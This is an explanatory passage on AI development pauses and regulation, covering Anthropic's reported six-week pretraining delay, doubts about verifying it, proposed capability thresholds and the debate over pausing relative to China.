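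Anthropic's six-week delay of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, doesn't fit this pattern if the company's account is accurate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before it started. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but smaller research projects have continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

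Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. In October, before it sold shares to the public, it told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something, but outsiders can't tell how much difference the delay made.

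The delay is also small compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to, even with a complete six-week halt.

Competition limits how long a company will wait on its own. Amodei wants a law barring developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

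Both companies therefore want common rules. Amodei would make compliance compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, and let regulators block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't proposed any values for the thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easy to measure, but it would miss some changes in danger. For example, connecting a model to a bank's payment system makes it more dangerous without changing how well it predicts text.

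*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Eli Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, then resume slowly if the talks fail.

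Their disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If it takes a year, American companies might be able to slow down alone and stay ahead. If it takes ten, they would need China to slow down too. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.
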